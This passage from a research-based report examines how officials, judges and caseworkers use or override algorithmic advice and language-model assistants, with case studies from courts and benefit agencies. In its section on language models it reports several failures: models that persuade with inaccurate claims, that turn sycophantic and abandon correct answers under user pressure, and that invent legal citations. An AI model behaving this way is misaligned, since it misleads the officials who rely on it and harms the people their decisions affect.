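Judges departed from the advice more for some groups than for others. They were more lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high-risk. Judges may accept that rating and still have a different aim in sentencing, since a nineteen-year-old may well be more likely to reoffend than a forty-year-old, but many judges would also consider him less to blame. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges were also more lenient towards defendants who were employed or married, and gave black defendants longer sentences than the advice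 implied. The longer sentences for black defendants are harder to defend as a difference in aims and may reflect prejudice, although the records can't rule out that judges saw other facts missing from the data.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good but unrecorded reasons for imprisoning some of them, the true increase in reoffending would have been larger.

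The records don't show why the judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One possible reason is the conflict over youth. Judges who want to treat young defendants leniently may stop finding the scores relevant after repeatedly seeing high scores for them. Or the judges may have considered the scores at first only because the scores were new. If the conflict is the reason, the decline should be steepest in cases with young defendants. If the novelty wore off, the decline should be similar for all ages, and newly appointed judges should start by following the scores closely.

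### A fault that showed wrong scores

The best evidence on whether officials notice bad advice comes from Allegheny County, where the fault described earlier caused the child-welfare hotline's scoring tool to show staff wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been. Their data cover 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including 19 months before the county adopted the tool.

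Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But they chose different calls: among those whose correct score would have marked them for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The agency opened a new case after 21% of investigations, up from 18%, and found no need for services in 56%, down from 63%. These changes suggest that workers chose better, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the tool was the cause.

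When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of the calls whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the screen blindly, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whether or not the score was correct. Investigators later opened a case in more than half of the investigated calls whose displayed score was too low, but in only 15% of the others, which supports the workers' choices.

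Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. In the highest band, they investigated 66% of all calls the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked wrongly. They therefore closed 43% of the wrongly marked calls and, if wrong marks were fairly rare, roughly a third of the rightly marked ones. They would then be only about 1.3 times as likely to reject a wrong mark as a right one, and by the earlier arithmetic, overrides at that ratio would rarely improve accuracy. But that calculation treats the corrected score as the right answer, and a call with a correctly calculated high score may still need no investigation.

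The workers may not have known that anything was wrong with the scores. They could still see each family's correct history in the county's database, and a worker who read it and listened to the caller could reach the right decision without giving the score much thought. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether workers who started later would do as well. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice raises the same question. The score also came without an explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or persuaded workers that they did not need to open the database.

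### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a study in which Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the county's tool would have produced alone. It explains that reducing racial bias was one of the county's main reasons for adopting the tool. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them the new data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation.

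The table uses the corrected analysis to show the share of children whom workers investigated and the share whom the tool would have selected. It covers only calls in which workers had a choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

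In the first analysis, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it. The main finding therefore still held after the correction.

The simulation assumes that every child the tool rates as high-risk is investigated, which is 58% of all children. The workers investigated fewer, and the county probably lacked the staff to investigate that many, so the low cut-off might explain part of the tool's larger gap. As a rough check from the published counts, investigating only the children the tool marks for mandatory investigation would cover 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' rate of investigation lies between the rates at these two cut-offs, so at the workers' rate the tool's gap would probably be between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above the workers' 7.1.

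In the first two rows of the table, the gap is almost the same before and after the county adopted the tool. Workers reduced the disparity only in comparison with a fully automatic system that nobody used. In practice, they kept the tool, which had a larger gap, from widening the gap in their own decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

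Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached the more favourable conclusion that the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, case openings and removals from the home. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it doesn't. It can detect an improvement that a simple comparison over time would miss, for example if the gap would otherwise have grown, but it depends on a good comparison group. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2026.

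The right rate of investigation depends on how many children in each group need help, so these figures do not show what the gap should be. The corrected data also did not settle whether workers or the tool were more accurate. The first analysis put the tool ahead, 51.0% to 46.5%, while the second put the workers ahead, 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be said to be better. They also objected to the measure because it scores workers on the outcomes the tool predicts, which differ from those the workers are trying to predict.

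### What a very low override rate means

The American officials in these studies often overrode the advice, but reports on three European systems describe officials who hardly ever do. Poland's former system sorted unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. RisCanvi rates the risk posed by prisoners in Catalonia. Spanish police use VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Several offices that work in quite different ways could produce such low override rates, so the rates alone don't prove automation bias.

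Imagine three offices that each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and where officials agree with the system 97% of the time.

| Invented numbers | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, official agreed | 970 | 776 | 785 |
| Advice right, official disagreed | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Advice wrong, official agreed | 0 | 194 | 185 |
| Advice wrong, official disagreed | 30 | 6 | 15 |
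| Correct decisions | 1,000 | 782 | 800 |

In Office A, the system is very accurate and the officials catch every error. In Office B, the officials accept almost all of the system's advice and override it in 30 cases, chosen more or less at random. In Office C, the officials make up their minds before they see the advice, so it can't influence them. They agree with it because the developers trained the system on the office's past decisions, so it learned the officials' mistakes. For example, both may treat a foreign bank account as a sign of fraud. Only Office B shows automation bias. Telling the officials in Office C to trust the computer less wouldn't help, because its advice doesn't cause their mistakes.

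An agency can tell B and C apart by having officials decide a sample of files without the advice, as the judge in Dane County did in about half of the cases. To tell A apart from the other two, the agency needs an independent check of the answers.

Office rules also affect how often staff override advice. If an override requires a written justification and a manager's signature, busy staff may override only in the worst cases. Yet Allegheny's workers closed about a third of the calls marked as mandatory, despite needing a supervisor's approval. Frequent overrides don't prove careful review, since the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain and mostly chose worse than the algorithm.

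A low override rate does become informative when someone also knows how often the system is wrong. Officials can't correct more errors than they make overrides, so

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate.

In offices B and C, the system is wrong in 20% of cases and officials override it in 3%, so they can catch at most 15% of the errors. Office B actually catches 3% and office C 7.5%. For tools that predict crime with only moderate accuracy, an override rate of a few per cent would mean that officials accept most of the wrong predictions. Whether that is automation bias depends on whether the files gave them reason to doubt those predictions.

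## Language models in courts and ministries: a trial, usage logs and surveys

An agency can count how often officials override a system that recommends a specific decision, such as detaining or releasing someone. Overrides are much harder to count when an official asks a language model to explain a rule of evidence or draft a judgment. The official may keep some paragraphs of the draft, rewrite others and drop the rest, and nobody can tell from the final text whether that counts as following the advice. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on usage logs, output figures and surveys. The best evidence so far comes from a large trial in Pakistan's courts.

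### How a draft differs from a score

Unlike a risk score, which leaves the official to work out the reasons for a decision, a draft comes with reasons, and these may persuade the official even when they are wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems or people tried to change participants' opinions in typed conversations. The systems changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did, including champion debaters. The main reason seems to be that the systems said more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

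Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The systems' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the subject (5.4 points on a 100-point scale) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers checked 5 to 10 months later, but an official will usually have signed the decision long before then. The systems in this study were instructed to persuade, so officials who ask a legal question are in a different position from the participants.

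Unlike a score, which is the same for every reader, a language model's answer depends on the question, which often reveals what the official already thinks. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that a model will often switch to the user's view when the user firmly tells it that it is wrong, even if its first answer was right. When the models could not check the user's claim, as on contested policy, they behaved very differently from one another.

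A wrong suggestion in the question can mislead a model even if the user never objects to its answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), such suggestions lowered the accuracy of every model tested, and the most damaging was a wrong justification written by another model. A judge who pastes in one party's argument could have this problem if that party's lawyer drafted it with a model. In the legal consultations in *DLawBench* (2026), models similarly accepted the client's version of events without testing it, then built legal support for it.

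In the earlier example, an officer who is right 70% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the officer's question reveals his or her view, and that the system is right 90% of the time when that view is right but only 50% of the time when it is wrong. The system's overall accuracy falls only slightly, to 78%, but the two now agree in 78% of cases and are right in only 81% of those. The system also contradicts the officer in only 50% of the cases where the officer is wrong, down from 80%. An agency that tested the system with neutral questions would not detect this problem.

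Users may not notice sycophancy either. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants gave higher quality ratings to answers from models that flattered or agreed with them, and trusted those models more. Officials' satisfaction with an assistant is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good. But a sycophantic model can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices less polarised across a range of tasks, and that this benefit shrank when the researchers made the model more sycophantic.

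Drafts also take longer to verify than scores. An official who doubts a Public Safety Assessment score has nine inputs to check. Suppose a draft judgment contains 20 statements of law and fact, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one draft in three contains a mistake. Because the official doesn't know where the mistakes are, he or she has to check every statement, which takes an hour at three minutes each.

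### The trial with Pakistani judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and describe a trial of it in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of all trial judges in the country. These courts had 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

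JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old, and searches 129,235 documents, of which 943 are statutes and the rest are court opinions. When a judge types a question, the search engine finds the ten passages that best match its keywords and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the source. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases found by the search. The footnotes and instructions should make invented citations, which have led to the faulty rulings discussed in the next section, less likely and easier to spot. But a keyword search can miss a relevant case that uses different words, and a real case in a footnote may not support the claim it is cited for.

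The trial had three arms:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the generic course without receiving JudgeGPT.

Both courses had six lectures. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered subjects such as legal search tools, machine learning and bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

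The arms are so unequal because the trial grew in stages, according to its registered design, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024). In February 2024, the researchers randomly chose 487 of the first 979 volunteers to receive JudgeGPT and targeted training. The other 492 were the control group until that autumn, when they received JudgeGPT and the training too. Another 580 judges then volunteered, and the researchers randomly divided them into groups of 218, 180 and 182, one for each arm.

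So 979 of the 1,197 judges in the largest arm could not have been assigned to either of the other two. They also differed from the later volunteers. For example, they started out more confident in their own legal research, rating it about 6.7 out of 10, against 6.2. Only the 580 later volunteers provide a clean comparison of all three arms.

The difference affects the survey results. In the full sample, targeted training raised the share of judges who called themselves frequent users of generative AI by 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues limited the targeted arm to the 218 later volunteers, the rise was about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. In the control group, 55% of judges said they were frequent users despite having no access to JudgeGPT. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves, rather than with work done without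 AI.

### How much training changed use

After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in to JudgeGPT nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts each, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges who took the generic course. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold difference. Their estimates for the whole study show a wider gap, of 212 prompts against 25, but many judges in the targeted arm had the tool for longer, so the 40-week figures are a fairer comparison.

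Coursework explains some of the gap, because the targeted course required judges to use AI in assignments. But the course lasted only three weeks, and the gap kept growing long afterwards. The most likely explanation is that judges kept using the tool because they had learned what it was good for. Even so, the trained judges logged in only once or twice a week on average.

### More resolved cases, but an uncertain number

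Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. They tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges had received JudgeGPT with targeted training that March.

In the median district, this share was about 20%. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with that share resolved 1,848 more cases in the year than it would have with no such judges, which is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200. The judges did not report working longer hours.

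Volunteers were randomly chosen to get JudgeGPT first, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. A district with many volunteers would have a high share of judges with early access whatever the draw, and it might have been speeding up for other reasons, such as an energetic senior judge. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences before the trial between districts with high and low shares, which is reassuring. Comparing only districts where similar proportions of judges had volunteered could make the evidence more convincing.

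The results also cover just one year after the rollout, and the number of cases resolved nationally varies widely. It fell by about half from 2021 to 2022 and rose by 50% from 2023 to 2024. The method accounts for changes that affect all districts equally, but not for those that affect some more than others.

The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3%, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. In an average district, which has 20 judges, the four with JudgeGPT would each have resolved about 450 extra cases, while judges with JudgeGPT sent a little over 200 prompts each. More than two extra resolved cases per prompt seems unlikely unless the training changed how judges worked in other ways or their colleagues became faster too.

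The data may also contain an error. Mehmood and colleagues' summary statistics list the share of treated judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The mistake could be limited to that table, but if the main calculation used the same values, a few very large districts could have driven the result. That would also help explain its surprisingly small margin of error. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of treated judges, which limits the influence of extreme values, the estimate was still positive but just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. It also remained positive when they left out each region in turn.

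Output probably rose, but the 6.3% estimate is too uncertain for another court to use in planning. The claim that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50 is also too uncertain, because that calculation depends on the extra cases.

### Whether the quality of decisions held

Mehmood and colleagues say the extra output did not appear to reduce quality. They first cite the appeal rate, which averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases. It was lower in districts with more treated judges, by less than 1% at median exposure, but the evidence for any fall is weak.

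If the estimate is sound, it does rule out a large decline. If the extra cases had drawn appeals at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would have risen by a little over 1 per 1,000, well outside the margin of error. But the estimate comes from the same comparison of districts, with the same weaknesses, and covers only appeals within the district courts during the first year. Appeals to the higher courts take years, so nobody yet knows how many of these decisions those courts will reverse.

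The second piece of evidence comes from the judges' own writing. Participants submitted about 4,000 opinions through the courses, some from before the trial and some from after it, and the main analysis of quality covers 259 judges. A language model compared pairs of opinions by the same judge, one earlier and one later, and rated the later one better in 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. When both JudgeGPT arms were tested together, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.194). Judges may also have chosen to submit opinions they were proud of.

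Two Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs to test the model's choices. Excluding ties, the model agreed with the lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%). Random choices would agree half the time, so even the lawyers' agreement was modest.

Neither the lawyers nor the model had the case file, so they could judge whether an opinion set out the facts clearly and reasoned well from them, but not whether the facts were right. A language model may also rate prose higher when another language model helped to write it. Detection software classed about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated, and an estimated 8.5 percentage points more for judges with targeted training. The lawyers' agreement with the model doesn't remove this worry, because lawyers may like polished prose too.

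Judges with targeted training cited an estimated 2.9 fewer statutes and precedents per opinion than the control group, which averaged 7.4, a less favourable result than the summary suggests. The estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant by itself, but a joint test of the two JudgeGPT arms does show an effect on citations (p = 0.037). Fewer citations could mean more concise writing or less thorough legal reasoning.

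The paper is also inconsistent about judges who received the tool without targeted training. Mehmood and colleagues warn in the ethics appendix that access alone may reduce the quality of opinions. Their main results show a higher quality score for these judges, although that estimate is very uncertain.

The greatest weakness is that none of these measures shows whether judges followed wrong advice. A judge who caught every error in JudgeGPT's answers and a judge who copied some of them into well-written opinions could look the same in this data. Since the researchers have the chat logs and written opinions, they could ask lawyers to find wrong answers in a sample of chats and check whether the mistakes reached the judgments. That would give the share of wrong advice that judges rejected, called *b* in the earlier arithmetic.

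### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort the chats of 805 judges by task. The table shows the average share of a judge's chats for each task.

| Task | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 39.7% |
| Improving existing text | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes or cases | 11.8% |
| Advising on the ruling in a particular case | 7.8% |
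| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4.2% |
| Translation, critique, personal and other uses | 4.6% |

The researchers also classified the prompts by the role the judge gave the tool. Nearly 60% asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to produce or edit the text. In roughly another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as deciding the outcome, supplying the reasoning or drafting the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should end. Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

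Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not seem to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most chats, but a fifth is a lot when the work includes deciding who gets bail. The logs can't show how much these answers mattered. One judge might have wanted a second opinion on a decision already reached, while another might have wanted to save time on a long file late in the day.

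Judges who took the targeted course used the tool more for editing and summaries and less for general legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer and the answer is harder to check. But they also sent at least four times as many prompts as judges on the generic course. Even if the targeted course had halved the share of prompts in which judges handed over substantive work, each judge who took it would still have sent about twice as many such prompts. A court that trains its judges to use such a tool well should therefore also expect them to rely on it for more decisions.

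A model may also weigh a case differently from the judge who delegates it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students' had, and rewording the instructions did not bring them closer to the judges'. Some people would call that an improvement, but a judge who adopts a model's draft without rethinking the case may reach a different result than they would have alone, even if the draft contains no factual or legal mistake.

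### American federal judges

Federal judges in the United States report more cautious use. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 of them, and 112 (22.3%) answered. The sample consisted of 92 bankruptcy judges, 177 magistrate judges, 182 district judges and 51 appeals judges, according to the university's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides very little information about them.

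LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 61.6% of the respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly. In response to a different question, about what they used AI for, 50.9% said they did not use it in their work. Some judges who had tried a tool apparently did not consider themselves users, so the 61.6% figure probably overstates how far AI has become part of their routine.

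The published margin of error of 9 percentage points accounts for chance in which judges replied, but not for any systematic differences between those who replied and those who did not. About 69 of the 502 judges are known to have used a tool. The true share would be 14% if none of the 390 who did not reply had used one, and 91% if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but judges with strong views about AI, or some experience of it, may well have been more likely to reply.

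Judges used AI mostly for legal research (30% of judges) and reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8%, or about two judges, said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The same share said they used it to make decisions, and 4.5% said it informed their decisions.

These figures are far below the fifth of Pakistani prompts that handed over substantive work, but they are shares of judges who admitted to a practice in a survey, while the Pakistani figure is a share of recorded prompts. A Pakistani judge who delegated substantive work in one prompt in ten would appear in the logs but might not report it on a questionnaire. If there is a real difference, it could be partly because American judges have more staff to help with drafting.

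AI text also reaches judges through their staff. Nearly 40% of respondents said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several did not know what their staff used. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The clerk could see the problem at once because he or she had already done the research. If a clerk starts with the AI version, the judge may be the first person to check it, without knowing that it needs special care.

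Training is uneven. Of the judges who responded, 45.5% said their court administration had not provided any, and 15.7% were unsure. The other 38.9% remembered being offered training, and nearly three-quarters of them attended, or about 29% of all respondents. If American judges respond to training as the Pakistani judges did, more training would change which tasks they give to AI and probably increase how much they use it. Chambers rules also vary. A third of judges permitted their staff to use AI, 38% prohibited or discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy.

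### Office assistants in ministries

Several governments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. In its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, the UK government gave licences to 20,000 employees in bodies including the Home Office, the tax authority and the Ministry of Justice. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

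A later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), found a smaller time saving. It covers 3,549 staff who had Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025. The department surveyed users and a comparison group of staff without it. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) gives the average saving as 19 minutes a day and says that 73% of users reported better work. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, users rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did.

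All of these gains are self-reported. The department did not hand out licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial, so keen staff who already rated their work highly could account for some of the difference. People also find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. The earlier finding that people rate agreeable answers more highly is another reason to be cautious about the 73%.

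The Department for Business and Trade came closer to measuring quality. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025) evaluates a three-month trial with 1,000 licences. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that about 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and that the evaluators collected diaries and interviews and watched some people do set exercises. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. They also wrote better emails, but saved very little time on them. The advantage did not extend to tasks such as analysing data in Excel.

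The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and some tasks took longer with Copilot (Civil Service World, *Copilot*, 2025). This doesn't prove that the time was wasted, because staff may have spent it on work that nobody measured, and only 32% of participants completed the diaries. But it does show why minutes saved are a poor measure of results. Nineteen minutes is about as long as the full check of a fraud file took in the earlier example. Decisions could improve with no change in output if caseworkers spent the time on checking, but if managers raised caseloads instead, output could rise while checking stayed as limited as before.

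In an Australian government trial of Copilot, checking its answers used up some of the time saved. The Australian Government's *Productivity* reports that 69% of respondents said Copilot made them faster and 61% said it improved their work. But its answers could be unreliable and often lacked context, so staff had to verify and edit them. Up to 7% said it added time to their tasks. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* also reports that 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output. A manager who signs off a briefing may therefore not know which passages came from a model and may need extra checking.

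These evaluations provide little evidence about decisions that affect the public. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to staff in central offices but not to the frontline jobcentre staff who deal with claimants. The department could test whether an assistant improves benefit decisions by giving caseworkers the same old claims, letting a random half of the caseworkers use the assistant, and having experts mark the decisions without knowing who had used it. Some of the assistant's answers should contain known mistakes, so that the experts can count how many of them reach the final decisions.

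## Failures examined by inquiries and appeal courts

Inquiries and appeal courts that examine failed decisions often have the power to demand emails, drafts and legal advice that researchers never see. Automation bias explains less of what they found than one might expect, partly because in some of the worst systems no official could accept or reject the advice.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually supplied only a total for the year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights. If the person didn't provide payslips or bank statements, it treated the average as their actual earnings.

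In an invented example, a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while claiming $500 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method works reliably only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

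Compliance officers could have stopped such bills. Before Robodebt, they checked mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with social security law. In 2017, compliance officer Colleen Taylor told senior managers that the department was taking money people did not owe. That same year, tribunal members began setting aside debts based on averaging. The department kept its method and did not appeal, although an appeal could have produced a binding public ruling. In 2018, a law firm's draft advice also found the method unlawful,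 and the department that had asked for the advice left it as a draft.

The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. The government had already conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt of this kind had no lawful basis. When Justice Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, which it agreed to repay along with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

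Very little of this was automation bias, because an official who did the same division by hand would have raised the same unlawful debt. More attentive frontline staff could not have fixed the problem, because Taylor noticed it and her managers carried on.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score benefit applications by their estimated chance of being wrong, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

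Much of the harm came from what the authority did after selection. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could document all but €200 of her own share might have to repay the whole €10,000. The authority also stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. In the best-known case, which began in 2014 and affected about 300 families, officials acted on suspicions about the agency rather than on each family's score.

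Judges could have stopped the repayments, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefits, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed had little chance. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated the families in the 2014 case wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that year. Managers did not act on Palmen's memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020.

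A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. The state later offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised tens of thousands.

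Automation bias may have played a part here. A caseworker who saw a high score with no reasons attached could easily read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud. But a caseworker who ignored the score would still have applied the same rule and demanded the same sum. The model discriminated by helping to determine which families came under the rule, and the rule then made even a small gap ruinous. The school board experiments suggested that the scandal may also have made Dutch civil servants warier of algorithms.

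### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud, in October 2013. According to the claimants' account, set out by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, a form of averaging similar to Robodebt's. Someone who had worked for part of the quarter and truthfully reported no income for the rest could therefore appear to have committed fraud.

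MiDAS then sent the person a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency had also cut about a third of its staff, so fewer people were left to notice mistakes or answer calls. Many claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued in federal court.

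The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Officials may have caught most of the system's errors despite the 44% error rate. If 85 of 100 proposed findings were wrong, as in the first row, and officials approved all 15 correct ones, a 44% error rate would mean they also approved about 12 wrong ones and rejected the other 73. They would have caught 86% of the errors, far more than officials in most of the studies described earlier. This calculation assumes that both groups of cases were equally error-prone at the start, which is doubtful. Staff may have handled the cases in which the claimant had replied, or ones they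 had opened themselves. "Some human involvement" could also mean no more than a clerk entering data. The table therefore shows that a human step did not make the findings safe, but not how much the officials deferred to the system.

No official was involved in the 40,195 automatic findings, so none could have deferred to the system. The main causes were a bad inference about earnings, a rule that treated people who didn't respond as guilty, and an agency with too few staff to hear objections. Michigan refunded about $21 million. It agreed to pay another $20 million after the state's Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights.

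### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects missiles and aircraft by radar and can shoot them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft after the system classified each as an enemy missile. On 23 March, one unit hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. On 2 April, another unit hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

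The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to overrule the classification. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot unit's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what was in the sky. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

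Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the US Army, explains in *Patriot Wars* that tests had revealed problems with misclassified tracks well before the war. Neither the software nor the training had fully dealt with them. The Army had designed the system and trained for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow response could be fatal.

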